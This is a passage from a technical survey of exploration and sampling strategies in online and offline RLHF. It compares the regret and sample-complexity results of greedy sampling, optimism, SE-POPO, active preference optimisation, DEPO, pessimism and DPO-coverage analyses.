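Wu and colleagues compared greedy sampling with optimism on a small synthetic problem. Each prompt x was a vector of five random numbers between 0 and 1. There were six fixed responses, also random five-number vectors, and the reward of response a was xᵀWa, where W was a 5 × 5 matrix of random entries between 0 and 1. The optimistic learners added a bonus of 0.3 or 0.5 times each response's uncertainty, measured relative to the average response from π_ref. All the learners used β = 1 and drew the second response from π_ref. Wu and colleagues ran each experiment five times.

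Regret grew at nearly the same rate with and without a bonus. Greedy sampling ended with slightly higher total regret, which Wu and colleagues attribute to its larger constant. They plot the regret curves but don't tabulate the values. In further runs, greedy sampling also converged at β = 0.5 and β = 0.33.

These experiments don't test the case the two sides disagree about. With only six responses and five features, a learner soon has evidence about all of them, so a good response is unlikely to go undiscovered for long. The smallest β tested is also more than three times the 0.1 that Xie et al. and Xiong et al. used with language models. The rewards may also fall outside the theorem's assumed range of [0, 1]. With entries drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, xᵀWa averages about 3 unless the researchers rescaled it.

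### Regret that stays bounded

Kang argues that logarithmic regret under J makes greedy methods look slower than they are at finding the best response. In one round, temperature-zero regret, which scores only the top-ranked response, is

E[r*(x, a*(x)) − r*(x, â(x))],

where a*(x) has the highest true reward and â(x) has the highest estimated reward among the responses that π_ref can produce. The expectation is over prompts. Kang proves that the expected sum over all rounds stays below a constant, however large T becomes. The learner is greedy in the same sense as before, except that both responses come from the current policy.

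Besides realisability, the theorem needs two conditions:

- C1: A finite number of candidate reward functions can approximate all the others to any chosen accuracy, across every prompt and response at once. The class also has to contain the limits of its members, and rewards have to vary continuously with the response, which is automatic for discrete texts. Linear rewards with bounded weights satisfy C1, as do standard neural networks with bounded parameters.
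- C2: There is a gap Δ > 0 such that, under every candidate reward and for almost every prompt, the best response beats every other response by at least Δ.

Together these conditions rule out small positive regret. If two candidates differ by less than Δ/2 everywhere, they must rank the same response first, because such a difference can't close a gap of Δ. By C1, finitely many candidates are enough to come this close to all the others, so the class contains only finitely many rules for choosing the top response. Any two different rules disagree on a positive fraction of prompts, and because there are finitely many pairs, these fractions have a positive minimum, s. A wrong choice loses at least Δ in reward on each prompt where it occurs. The regret of any candidate is therefore either zero or at least sΔ.

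Any candidate reward with positive regret predicts comparisons between π_ref's responses worse than the true reward does, by at least a fixed amount γ₀. Because the ratio between the learner's policy and π_ref is bounded, the difference on the pairs the learner samples is at least γ₀ exp(−4B/β), where B is the largest absolute reward after centring rewards to average zero under π_ref. The probability that the fitted reward still has positive regret therefore falls exponentially with the number of labels, so the expected regret summed over all rounds is finite.

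An ordinary bandit algorithm can't achieve this, because it has to keep testing inferior responses and each test adds to its regret. The KL-regularised policy also keeps producing inferior responses at some minimum rate, but temperature-zero regret doesn't count the responses that the learner samples to get labels.

### How large the constant can be

The constant in Kang's theorem is of order log(N)/c, where N is now the number of candidates needed to approximate the class closely, and

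c = γ₀² exp(−8B/β) / (128 (log 2 + 2B)²).

Suppose a prompt has two responses that π_ref gives equally often, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. The learner has only two candidate reward functions, which differ in which response gets reward 1. This is close to the easiest possible problem, with B = 1/2 and γ₀ ≈ 0.23. At β = 1, the theorem bounds the total regret by about 895,000. A direct calculation, with ties broken by a coin toss, gives an expected total regret of about 6.

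At β = 0.1, the theorem's upper bound on total regret is about 4 × 10²¹, while the true total is about 23,000. The true total is large because the current policy gives its preferred response 99.995% of the time, so only about one pair in 11,000 contains both responses. The other pairs are uninformative, so a learner that starts with the wrong preference takes a long time to correct it. If the second response came from π_ref, as in Wu and colleagues' algorithm, half of all pairs would contain both responses, and the total would be about 5 for any β. The sampling rule therefore accounts for the exponential growth of the true regret in this example, although the proof overstates its size.

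The constant also depends on Δ. If the two rewards differ by 0.01 instead of 1, a learner that takes its second response from π_ref makes about 40,000 mistakes, which add about 400 to the regret. The regret is bounded for any fixed gap, but the bound grows without limit as the gap shrinks.

### How restrictive the conditions are

C1 is mild, but C2 is much stronger than it first appears because it applies to every candidate reward function, not only the true one. Suppose one candidate ranks response a first, another ranks response b first, and a continuous path in the class connects them. Where the top response changes along that path, two responses tie for first, which violates C2. If such paths connect all the candidates, C2 can hold only if they agree on the best response to almost every prompt, which leaves the learner with nothing to find out. This rules out the class of linear rewards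 with all weight vectors in a box and the class of neural networks with all parameter settings below some bound. C2 is better suited to a finite list of clearly different reward functions.

The condition is hard to satisfy for text even under a single reward function, since changing one word of the best answer often produces another that is just as good. Kang defends C2 as a restriction to differences that people can reliably notice. A user loses almost nothing if the model picks the slightly worse of two nearly tied answers. But the proof requires the regret to reach exactly zero, so it doesn't cover near-ties.

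Kang's simulations use the same kind of problem as those of Wu and colleagues, with a uniform π_ref and a fixed set of 20,000 prompts. To obtain a clear gap between the best and second-best responses, the code generated random problems until the gap was at least 0.2 on every prompt. The 47th problem qualified, with a minimum gap of 0.27 and an average gap of 1.9. In 50 runs of 200 rounds at each of β = 1, 0.5 and 0.33, the regret per round fell close to zero before round 100, and total regret then levelled off.

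The true reward satisfied the gap condition, but the class the learner searched did not, because it included W = 0, under which all six responses tie. Kang acknowledges this and presents the simulations as an illustration of the theorem rather than a test. The simulations also suggest that a gap under the true reward may be enough in practice, in which case the result would hold more widely than the proof establishes.

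### What greedy sampling gains and gives up

The main advantage of greedy sampling is computational. The learner needs no confidence set, no search for the two reward functions that disagree most, and no second policy trained to maximise uncertainty. Wu and colleagues found these steps too hard to implement for an optimistic baseline in their experiments on preferences that no single reward generates, so they used a tournament among several sampled responses instead. A greedy learner only has to fit a reward and reweight π_ref, or do both at once with the DPO loss. Kang's theorem also covers the DPO version, under the conditions that make the two approaches equivalent.

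In return, defenders of sampling without a bonus accept a worse dependence on β. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the extra factor and call for large-scale experiments. Their analysis also treats each response as a single action, so it doesn't cover conversations with several turns. At β = 0.1, their bound is too weak to explain why greedy methods work on language models. Any explanation has to use something more specific than the worst-case ratio, such as a π_ref that already produces good responses fairly often, or coverage that improves as the policy improves.

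The two theorems also support different versions of the method. Standard online DPO samples both responses from the current policy, as Kang assumes. Sampling the second from π_ref instead keeps the pairs informative in the two-response example, but it doesn't help with a good response that π_ref rarely produces.

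## The case for choosing which responses to compare

A label depends on both responses in a pair, so a learner that samples the right response can still learn almost nothing if the other response is poorly chosen. XPO and the method of Wu and colleagues take the second response from π_ref, while VPO and standard online DPO take both responses from the current policy. Critics have constructed problems on which these rules fail for a very long time, and have proposed learners that keep changing what they compare against.

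### Saturation

Suppose three responses have rewards 10, 8 and 0. The first beats the third with probability σ(10) ≈ 0.99995, and the second beats it with probability σ(8) ≈ 0.99966. If the learner compares each of the two good responses with the bad one 1,000 times, there is a 68% chance that the bad one loses every time, in which case the labels do not distinguish the two good responses. In a direct comparison, the better of the two wins about 88% of the time, so a majority vote over nine such comparisons identifies it with 99.8% probability.

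The cause is the flatness of the logistic curve at large gaps. The reciprocal of its slope at a gap z is

1/σ′(z) = 2 + e^z + e^(−z).

A small error in an estimated win probability therefore produces an error in the reward gap that is larger by this factor. An error of 0.0001 in the win probability produces an error of 0.0004 in the gap when the responses are equally good, and about 2 when the gap is 10.

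*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) traces the exponential dependence on R_max to this conversion. A proof can use the labels to bound errors in win probabilities, but regret is a loss of reward. To convert between them, the proof divides by the slope, which in the worst case multiplies the bound by about exp(R_max). The constant κ in the earlier proofs is the same factor.

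The factor exp(1/β), which becomes exp(R_max/β) when rewards run from 0 to R_max, reflects how rarely the learner may sample a response that it needs to see. The factor exp(R_max) instead reflects how little a label reveals once the learner has sampled both responses. Doubling β and every reward squares exp(R_max) but leaves the optimal policies unchanged, because they depend only on r/β. Halving β alone squares exp(R_max/β) and leaves the labels unchanged. Numerical rewards would remove the saturation problem, but the learner might still rarely sample the responses it needs.

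### A bonus that avoids the best response

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives a counterexample for each of two sampling rules. The first is for VPO, whose bonus depends on a fixed calibration policy.

There are three responses, a₀ with reward 1 and a₁ and a₂ with reward 0. The reference policy and VPO's starting policy both give each response probability 1/3. The calibration policy gives a₁ and a₂ probability p each, with p below 1/4, so it gives a₀ more than half.

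With probability 4/9, the first pair does not include a₀. The label then contains no information about a₀, so the bonus alone determines its estimated reward. VPO's bonus is the best value achievable under the estimated reward, minus that reward's average under the calibration policy. Since the calibration policy usually produces a₀, the bonus is largest when the estimate for a₀ is 0 and the estimate for a₁ or a₂ is R_max. The next policy gives a₀ probability at most 1/(2 + exp(R_max/β)), so the next pair almost certainly leaves it out too.

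Li and Yan prove that if R_max/β is at least 3, then for any positive bonus weight there is a probability of at least 4/(9e), or about 16%, that VPO falls at least 1/2 short of the optimal J in every round from the second up to

½ exp(R_max/β).

With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the failure would last about 11,000 rounds. Li and Yan note that the best values of β for InstructGPT were around 0.01 and 0.02. At β = 0.02, the failure would last more than 10²¹ rounds.

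VPO's estimate of how a₀ compares with the other two responses is uncertain, but the algorithm keeps comparing those two with each other. This behavior depends on the calibration policy. If that policy produced only a₁ and a₂, the same bonus would raise the estimate for a₀, and VPO would find a₀ almost immediately. According to the earlier critique by Li, Oh and Li, VPO uses rejected responses for calibration in practice, and in this problem those would be a₁ and a₂ until the learner sampled a₀.

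### Comparing with a fixed reference policy

One remedy is to draw the second response from the calibration policy, so that each label concerns the gap the bonus measures. Li and Yan regard XPO and SELM as versions of this approach that use π_ref as the calibration policy, but Li, Oh and Li describe SELM as drawing both responses from the current policy.

In the second counterexample, this remedy fails because of saturation. The response a₀ has reward 0, a₁ has reward R_max and a₂ has reward R_max − 2. The reference policy gives a₁ and a₂ a probability of 1/M each, where M is at least 4, and gives a₀ the rest. When R_max is 10, these are the three responses from the saturation example.

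If M is large, nearly every reference response is a₀, and it loses to both of the others nearly every time. While it has lost every comparison, the learner's best fit gives a₁ and a₂ the same estimated reward, R_max. Its policy therefore divides its probability equally between them, when it should strongly prefer a₁. For β of at most 1 and M of at most exp(R_max/β), Li and Yan prove that there is a probability of at least 1/64 that the policy falls at least 0.01 short of the optimal J in every round from the second up to

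min(M, ½ exp(R_max)).

The guaranteed loss and probability are small, but calculating them directly gives larger values. With R_max = 10, M = 1,000 and β = 0.1, the failure has about an 11% chance of lasting 1,000 rounds, and the policy loses about 0.93 per round. Even after the first informative pair arrives, the learner waits about 1,000 rounds for each further comparison of a₁ with a₂.

Drawing both responses from the current policy would solve this problem quickly, because half of the pairs would compare a₁ with a₂ once the policy had shifted to those two responses. Drawing the second response from π_ref would solve the first problem, where π_ref gives a₀ a third of the time. The two results show that a fixed choice of source can be poorly suited to what the learner still needs to find out, though they don't rule out either source in general.

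### Comparing successive policies

Li and Yan's own algorithm updates the calibration policy in every round:

1. Sample one response from the previous policy π_{t−1} and one from the current policy π_t.
2. Get a label and add the pair to the data.
3. Choose the reward r that maximises the log-likelihood of all the labels plus α_t times a bonus. The bonus is the best penalised value achievable under r, minus the average of r under π_t.
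4. Make the next policy the optimal one for r.

The bonus now favours reward estimates under which the learner could improve on its current policy. In the first counterexample, if the policy gave only a₁ and a₂, the bonus would favour a high estimate for a₀. In the second, once two successive policies have both moved to a₁ and a₂, their responses provide the direct comparison the learner needs.

The guarantee covers a bandit with A unrelated responses and no prompts. It also assumes that π_ref is not too badly misaligned with people's preferences. Formally, whenever one response's reward exceeds another's by at least log τ, π_ref must give the better response at least 1/M of the probability that it gives the worse one. The regret under J is then at most

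(τ + M^β T^((β+1)/(β+2))) × poly(A, R_max, log T).

The degree of the polynomial does not depend on β. When β is 0, the bound grows as √T. The exponent of T rises to 0.524 at β = 0.1 and to 2/3 at β = 1.

Poor coverage by π_ref does much less harm here than in the counterexample. With M = 1,000 and β = 0.1, the factor M^β is only 2, whereas the sampling rule in the counterexample can fail for M rounds. The bound can still become exponential in R_max if M is extremely large. A response with reward R_max is worth finding if π_ref gives it a probability above roughly exp(−R_max/β), and when M is as large as exp(R_max/β), M^β equals exp(R_max). The bound is therefore polynomial only if one treats M as a separate parameter.

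A more serious limitation for language models is the dependence on A. Even at β = 0, the bound contains A²R_max√T, which is weaker than the trivial bound R_max T until T exceeds A⁴. With only 100 responses, T must exceed 100 million rounds. Li and Yan leave prompts to future work, and their analysis provides no way to use feedback on one response to improve the estimate for another.

### A slower rate for a smaller constant

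The logarithmic bounds for greedy sampling grow much more slowly with T, but they include an exponential in 1/β. The table compares the leading factors in Wang and colleagues' greedy bound with those of Li and Yan for a million rounds. The greedy bound has the same order for comparisons as for numerical rewards. The table omits constants, M, the polynomial in A, and the factor log(NT/δ) in the greedy bound.

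| β | Greedy sampling, (1/β) exp(2/β) log T | Successive policies, T^((β+1)/(β+2)) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 102 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| 0.1 | 67 billion | 1,400 |

Greedy sampling has a better guarantee than comparing successive policies when the penalty is strong, but a worse one when it is weak. Kang's bound on temperature-zero regret does not grow with T, but its constant is also exponential in 1/β.

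Li and Yan conjecture that this trade-off is unavoidable, and that any learner without exponential factors must accept a slower rate in T, with an exponent that depends on β. The broad form of the conjecture looks doubtful because the uncertainty-bonus method in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* learns from comparisons with regret of about (d/β) log(NT/δ) when the penalty is KL. This bound has no factor of exp(1/β), unlike the bounds for greedy sampling, and κ stays small because rewards are between 0 and 1. A version of the conjecture that concerns only exp(R_max) could still be true.

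It is also odd that Li and Yan's rate gets worse as β rises, while the other bounds improve. They say a stronger pull towards π_ref slows the learning of preferences. But a stronger pull also makes small reward errors matter less, and their proof doesn't use this. Like the older √T proofs, it adds up the reward errors without squaring them, so the slow rate may come from the analysis rather than the algorithm.

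### SE-POPO

Chen and colleagues try to avoid the exponential dependence on R_max. They measure success by ordinary expected reward and set β below the order of 1/√T, which makes the KL penalty negligible. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, has an inner procedure called POPO that learns to beat a fixed opponent, and an outer loop that replaces the opponent.

POPO draws one response from its current policy and the other from the opponent, π_sam. It minimises the DPO loss minus α times the win rate that the candidate policy predicts for itself against π_sam. XPO's bonus rewards a candidate for promising more reward, whereas POPO's rewards it for promising more wins. The corresponding measure of success is the preference-based regret,

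Σ [P(π* beats π_sam) − P(π_t beats π_sam)],

where π* is now the policy with the highest expected reward. The labels provide direct evidence about these win probabilities, so the proof doesn't have to divide by the slope of the logistic curve. With win probabilities linear in d known features, the preference-based regret is about

√(dT log N) + βT KL(π*‖π_ref),

where N is the number of candidate reward functions. The second term is small because β is small.

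A policy can have low preference-based regret against a weak opponent even when its responses have noticeably lower reward than the best ones. Suppose the best response has reward 10 and the policy always gives one with reward 8, losing 2 in reward per round. If the opponent always gives a response with reward 0, the preference-based regret is only 0.0003 per round. If the opponent instead gives the response with reward 8, the best response would win with probability 0.88 and the policy's response wins with probability 0.5, so the regret is 0.38 per round.

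Chen and colleagues make this precise in a lemma. Let y* be the best response, y the learner's response and y′ the opponent's. If y is at most 1 better than y′ in reward, then

r*(y*) − r*(y) ≤ 20 R_max [P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)].

Converting wins to reward therefore introduces a factor that grows linearly, not exponentially, with R_max, as long as the opponent's reward is not far below the learner's.

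The outer loop produces such an opponent gradually. SE-POPO starts with π_ref as the opponent, runs POPO, makes the resulting policy the next opponent, and repeats this for about R_max intervals. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 10 and the first opponent always gives a response with reward 0. The best response beats it almost every time. If POPO learns to always give one response, and that response's win rate is within five percentage points of the best, it wins at least 95% of the time, so its reward is at least 2.9. With this response as the next opponent, the same accuracy guarantees a reward of at least 5.9, and a third interval guarantees about 8.5. SE-POPO therefore never has to distinguish a reward of 8 from one of 10 by comparing both with 0.

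Ignoring constants and logarithms, SE-POPO finds a policy within ε of optimal after

d R_max⁷ log N / ε²

labels. Chen and colleagues describe this as the first bound of its kind that is polynomial in the reward range, answering a question that Xie and colleagues had left open. For R_max = 5, the factor R_max⁷ is about 78,000, compared with 485 million for the factor exp(4R_max) in XPO's bound. The comparison with κ², which appears in the label bound of Xiong and colleagues, is closer, and R_max⁷ becomes the smaller of the two only when R_max exceeds about 6.5. This is a large range, but not an implausible one if the possible responses include both a correct proof and gibberish.

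The polynomial bound also depends on what d contains. Chen and colleagues' main theorem assumes that win probabilities are linear in known features, whereas most of the theory assumes that rewards are linear in them. If rewards are linear, the logistic curve makes the win probabilities nonlinear, and Chen, Zhong and colleagues' earlier bound on the eluder dimension of such a class grows exponentially with the range of scores. Chen and colleagues extend their result to general classes using another complexity measure, but this removes the exponential only if that measure doesn't grow exponentially with R_max.

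POPO's bonus requires fresh samples from every candidate policy during training, which Chen and colleagues found too slow. They instead use a simplified bonus that rewards a policy for making the opponent's responses less likely. This changes one line of DPO, and they show that it preserves the preference-based guarantee up to a similar KL term when β is small enough. In their experiments, SE-POPO scored slightly higher than XPO on most measures.

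### Paying only for informative labels

The methods above get a label for every pair they produce. Active learning generates or collects many candidate pairs and has people label only some of them. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) cites ten recent papers that do this for preference data.

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) lets the learner choose the prompt as well as both responses. It first shows how choosing prompts at random can fail. Its example has N prompts with two responses each, and response a is better than a′ on every prompt. The difference between the two feature vectors is (1, 0) on all but one prompt, where it is (−1/2, √3/2). If the learner labels T random prompts and T is much smaller than N, it will probably never see the unusual one. The reward gap is log(N − 1), so a probably wins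 every labeled comparison. The learner then concludes that only the first feature matters and chooses the wrong response on the unusual prompt. With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, this happens with at least 98% probability, and the chosen response's reward is about 9.2 lower than the better one's.

However, Das and colleagues measure performance on the worst prompt, and the loss averaged over all 10,000 prompts is less than 0.001. The example is a good argument for active selection when rare prompts matter, as they do in safety, but it doesn't show that random prompts are inefficient for average reward.

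Their algorithm, Active Preference Optimization (APO), keeps the matrix

H = λI + Σ σ′(estimated gap) z zᵀ,

where z is the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in a past comparison. In each round, APO asks about the prompt and pair with the largest uncertainty √(zᵀH⁻¹z). Its worst-case loss falls as √(κ/T), compared with κ/√T for the closest earlier method, by Mehta and colleagues. For a reward range of 5, where κ is about 150, the improvement would reduce the number of labels by a factor of about 150. Mehta and colleagues also chose the second response at random, which Das and colleagues criticise because a random answer almost always loses.

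APO can still use labels on saturated pairs. It selects the pair whose reward gap is most uncertain, even if labeling another pair would reduce uncertainty more. Because of the factor σ′, a comparison of two equally good responses adds about 5,500 times as much to H as one with a reward gap of 10. If the most uncertain pair has a gap that large, its label barely changes H, and APO is likely to choose the pair again. Das and colleagues believe that the √κ is unavoidable when one measures loss in reward. SE-POPO's bound suggests that a learner can avoid it by comparing responses of similar quality, at least under the bound's assumptions.

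In an experiment with GPT-2 and film reviews, a batch version of APO selected comparisons from a pool of 5,000. A reward model trained on the 5% it selected was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. Both here and in a dialogue task with a 2-billion-parameter model, policies trained with APO's reward model won 60% of comparisons against policies trained with the random baseline's. Both tasks used an automatic scorer in place of people, and APO chose from a fixed pool of responses. The researchers built the dialogue pool so that more than half of its pairs were close in reward.

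### Experimental design during online learning

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) combines query selection with random exploration like Wu and Sun's, which adds noise to the estimated reward weights. The basic version has regret of about √(κd³T), which reduces Wu and Sun's factor of d³ to d^(3/2). For ten features, the factor falls from 1,000 to about 32. The result also drops the assumption of linear transitions, but in every round the algorithm must call an oracle that can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward.

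A second version of the algorithm uses fewer labels. It collects unlabelled pairs until labelling them all would increase the determinant of V = λI + Σ z zᵀ by a fixed factor. It then chooses which to label using D-optimality, a criterion from experimental design that favours the set of comparisons with the largest determinant, and therefore the smallest confidence ellipsoid. Finding that set exactly is hard, so the algorithm adds one comparison at a time, always the one that increases the determinant most. It stops when the determinant reaches the value that labelling every pair once would have given.

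Suppose there are two features, V starts as the identity matrix, and a batch contains 99 pairs that test only the first feature and one that tests only the second. Labelling every pair once raises the determinant of V to 100 × 2 = 200. Splitting 27 labels almost equally between the two features raises it to 15 × 14 = 210, but the learner has to ask about the one pair that tests the second feature 13 or 14 times.

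The learner needs only about d log T batches, and people can label all the pairs in a batch at once. The regret bound increases by only a constant factor. The lower bound by Sekhari and colleagues rules out any saving in the worst-case rate. In a simulated pole-balancing task with synthetic preferences, the version with experimental design needed far fewer queries than the others and reached the highest reward. That result is weak evidence about text, where the features are much less reliable. Because V omits the factor σ′, this design avoids redundant comparisons but not saturated ones.

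### Bonuses computed from past comparisons

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same matrix, V, in a DPO-style method called DEPO. DEPO represents each response by the average of a frozen language model's last-layer activations, reduced to 512 numbers, and uses V to measure how well past comparisons cover a new pair. It adds this uncertainty to the estimated reward gap inside POPO's bonus, so a policy gains more from responses whose comparison with the opponent is still uncertain.

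DEPO's theory is weaker than its description suggests. Its preference-based regret is at most about e^(O(S)) d√T, plus a term for fitting the labels, where S bounds the size of the reward weights. The bound therefore again depends exponentially on the reward scale, even though the regret counts only win probabilities. Zhang and colleagues also give a bound that depends on the data. If every direction in feature space receives an average squared difference of at least g per round, the factor d√T becomes √(dT/g), plus a term that doesn't grow with T. But they assume that difference vectors have length at most 1, so g cannot exceed 1/d, and √(dT/g) is at least d√T. The second bound is therefore never smaller than the first, ignoring logarithmic factors.

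The practical version also departs from the theory by evaluating the bonus only on stored pairs, which avoids fresh sampling. The uncertainty of a stored pair doesn't depend on the policy being trained, so the bonus can only change how strongly that pair affects the update. It no longer directly rewards the policy for moving towards uncertain responses.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and three rounds of training, DEPO had a win rate of 92.8% on one set of prompts, against 92.4% for POPO and 91.2% for online DPO. DEPO also collected comparisons that were spread more evenly across feature space.

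A separate test of DEPO's sampling rule gives more direct evidence about which responses to compare. When both responses came from the current policy, the final model had a win rate of 92.5% and an average reward of 0.21. When one came from the previous policy and the other from π_ref, the win rate was almost the same, at 91.7%, but the average reward was only −2.63. Zhang and colleagues suggest that comparisons with the starting model are too easy to refine the policy, as we would expect from saturation. The small difference in win rate has a similar explanation if the opponent was the starting model, as it was in Chen and colleagues' version of this test. Once a model beats a weak opponent nearly every time, further improvement hardly changes its win rate.

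## The case for fixed data, and what online feedback adds

The methods described so far all request new labels during training. Annotators have to be available throughout, and developers have little time to check each batch before the model learns from it. With a fixed dataset, developers can gather the labels once, check them, discard the careless ones and reuse the rest for many models. But training can move the model towards responses that the dataset hardly covers, where reward estimates are unreliable. The standard remedy in theory is pessimism, which means treating uncertain responses as if they were as bad as the data allow. The data then only have to cover one good policy.

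### Pessimism

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves such a guarantee for linear rewards with d features, Bradley-Terry labels and no KL penalty. The learner starts with the confidence set from the online proof, an ellipsoid of reward weights around the maximum-likelihood estimate. It scores each policy by the lowest expected reward that any weights in the ellipsoid assign to it, and returns the policy with the highest score.

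Pessimism is safer than using the estimate itself. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards 1, 0 and 0, and the dataset compares A with B thousands of times but C with B only once. C wins that comparison half the time, and when it does, the maximum-likelihood estimate puts C's reward as far above B's as the assumed range permits. If the range permits a gap of 2, the learner prefers C to A and loses 1 in reward. Its expected loss is therefore about 0.5, however often the dataset compares A with B. A pessimistic learner chooses A, because a single win is weak evidence for C. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which plain maximum likelihood has an expected loss of at least 0.1 for every dataset size n above 1, while the pessimistic learner's loss shrinks as 1/√n.

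In general, the pessimistic learner's loss is at most about κΛ√(d/n), where κ measures the flatness of the logistic curve and

Λ = ‖Σ^(−1/2) (E_π*[φ] − v)‖.

Here Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the n comparisons, and v is a fixed vector, such as the average features of a baseline policy. Λ measures coverage and is large if π* differs from the baseline in a direction that few comparisons test. For example, if the difference has length 1 and only 1% of comparisons test its direction, Λ² is 100. In the worst case, no method can improve on Λ√(d/n) by more than a constant factor.

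The guarantee also holds with any other policy in place of π*, so the learner does nearly as well as the best policy the data cover, even if they do not cover π*.

To get within ε of the best policy, the learner needs about κ²dΛ²/ε² labels. A dataset designed to test every feature direction can reduce Λ² to about d, which brings the number of labels to about κ²d²/ε². This is the same order as the bound for Xiong and colleagues' online algorithm, so for linear rewards these bounds show no advantage for an online learner over a well-designed dataset.

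For a neural network, finding the lowest plausible reward is as hard as computing an exploration bonus. Zhu and colleagues list approximations from other offline methods. They also suggest that InstructGPT's penalty for moving away from the original model acts as a form of pessimism, because it keeps the policy near responses the data cover.

### The fast rate from a fixed dataset

When the objective includes a KL penalty, pessimism can reduce the number of labels from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves this for reward feedback on responses from π_ref. Its algorithm resembles KL-UCB but subtracts the bonus b instead of adding it, so it returns the policy proportional to π_ref(a) exp((r̂(a) − b(a))/β).

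The KL-UCB proof also works with pessimism in place of optimism. It bounds the loss using the average squared error under a policy between π* and the learner's own. With optimism, that average is largest under the learner's policy. A pessimistic learner never overrates a response, so moving from π* towards the learner's policy shifts probability away from the responses with the largest errors. The average is then largest under π*, so the data only need to be informative about responses that π* gives.

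The learner needs about D*² log N/(βε) labels, where N is the number of candidate rewards and D*² is the average of the earlier coverage coefficient over responses from π*. Older proofs of the 1/ε rate used the coefficient's maximum over all responses. In the rare-response example, π* usually produces the response that π_ref almost never produces, so the average is 957 and the maximum is 1,000, and the change hardly matters.

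The change matters much more when good responses are common and some bad ones are rare. Suppose π_ref gives a good response half the time and splits the other half equally among a million bad ones. The good response has reward 1, the bad ones have reward 0, and β = 0.1. If the responses' rewards are unrelated, the maximum is 2 million but the average is about 93.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound in which the largest value of π*/π_ref replaces D*². That value is 2 in the example with a million bad responses, so the two bounds can be far apart, but the lower bound shows that any algorithm needs more samples when coverage of π* is poor. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) describes coverage of π* as necessary and sufficient for this problem. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under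 Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) extends the 1/ε rate to forward KL, again with a pessimistic algorithm.

Zhao and colleagues remove the coverage condition altogether for some other penalties, those based on a strongly convex f-divergence such as the mixture of KL and chi-squared. This result is less encouraging than it may seem, because such a penalty keeps the optimal policy so close to π_ref that the learner has little need for data about rare responses.

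Pessimism isn't necessary for the 1/ε rate under ordinary KL either. Wu and colleagues obtain this rate with the plain maximum-likelihood estimate, using a fixed dataset that covers π*. By their bounded-ratio lemma, data that cover π* also cover whatever policy the learner returns, up to a factor of exp(2/β). Pessimism avoids this factor.

### What DPO needs and what unlabelled samples add

Few developers use explicit pessimism. Many run DPO on the fixed comparisons, and others fit a reward model to the comparisons and train the policy against it. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) ask how much coverage each approach needs. They call the second approach "online RLHF" because training samples from the current policy, although it collects no new labels.

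They show that DPO needs global coverage, meaning that no policy gives any response more than C times as often as π_ref does. This includes policies that always give the same response, so π_ref must give every possible response with probability at least 1/C. C is therefore at least the number of possible responses.

Their counterexample has three responses, and π_ref never produces the third. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between a policy's probabilities for the two responses in a pair. If the policy lowers both probabilities by the same factor, the loss doesn't change, and the freed probability can go to the third response. Song and colleagues show that the failure persists even if the policy's implied rewards must be accurate for each response separately. With β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 in both implied rewards lets the policy give the third response 9.5% of the time. Its KL divergence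 from π_ref is then infinite, so J is minus infinity.

A real language model gives every text some positive probability, so the divergence would be finite but could still be large. If π_ref assigns the third response a probability of 10⁻²⁰, that response adds about 0.42 to the penalty, while the maximum reward is 1.

Sampling from the current policy prevents this. When the third response appears in a sample, the training algorithm computes its probability under π_ref and applies the penalty without a label. If the reward model's scores lie between −R′ and R′, the trained policy's KL divergence from π_ref is at most 2R′/β. The data then need to cover only policies within that distance, and the loss is at most about C√e. Here C is now the largest probability ratio among those policies, and e is the reward model's mean squared error on responses from π_ref.

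This weaker condition can still be very demanding. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the permitted divergence is 20, so a policy may always give a response that π_ref produces with probability e^(−20). If such a response exists, C is at least 485 million. The separation also depends partly on assuming a bounded reward model. Song and colleagues acknowledge that an unbounded reward model would allow the same failure, and that DPO would have the same guarantee if one could discard all policies too far from π_ref.

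They also doubt Zhu and colleagues' suggestion that the KL penalty can replace pessimism, because a policy can have a modest divergence from π_ref and still give some response exponentially more often than π_ref does. They conjecture that online RLHF has no meaningful guarantee when the data cover only π*. Wu and colleagues later gave such a guarantee for the exact KL-regularised solution with bounded rewards, but it includes an exponential factor, which supports the doubt.

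| Learner | What the data must cover | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pessimistic, no KL penalty | π*, or the policy to compete with | κ²dΛ²/ε² labels |
| Pessimistic, with KL penalty | π* | D*² log N/(βε) labels |
| Online RLHF with a bounded reward model | Every policy within KL divergence 2R′/β of π_ref | Loss of about C√e |
| DPO | Every policy | Loss of about C√e, with a much larger C |

Song and colleagues turn this analysis into a method called HyPO, which runs DPO on the fixed comparisons and adds a KL penalty computed from fresh, unlabelled responses. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% and DPO had 44.4%, with GPT-4 as the judge. HyPO also stayed closer to the starting model, with a KL divergence of 49, compared with 69 for DPO. Some of the benefit of online training therefore requires no new feedback, though HyPO had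 a lower win rate than the reward-model approach in earlier work.

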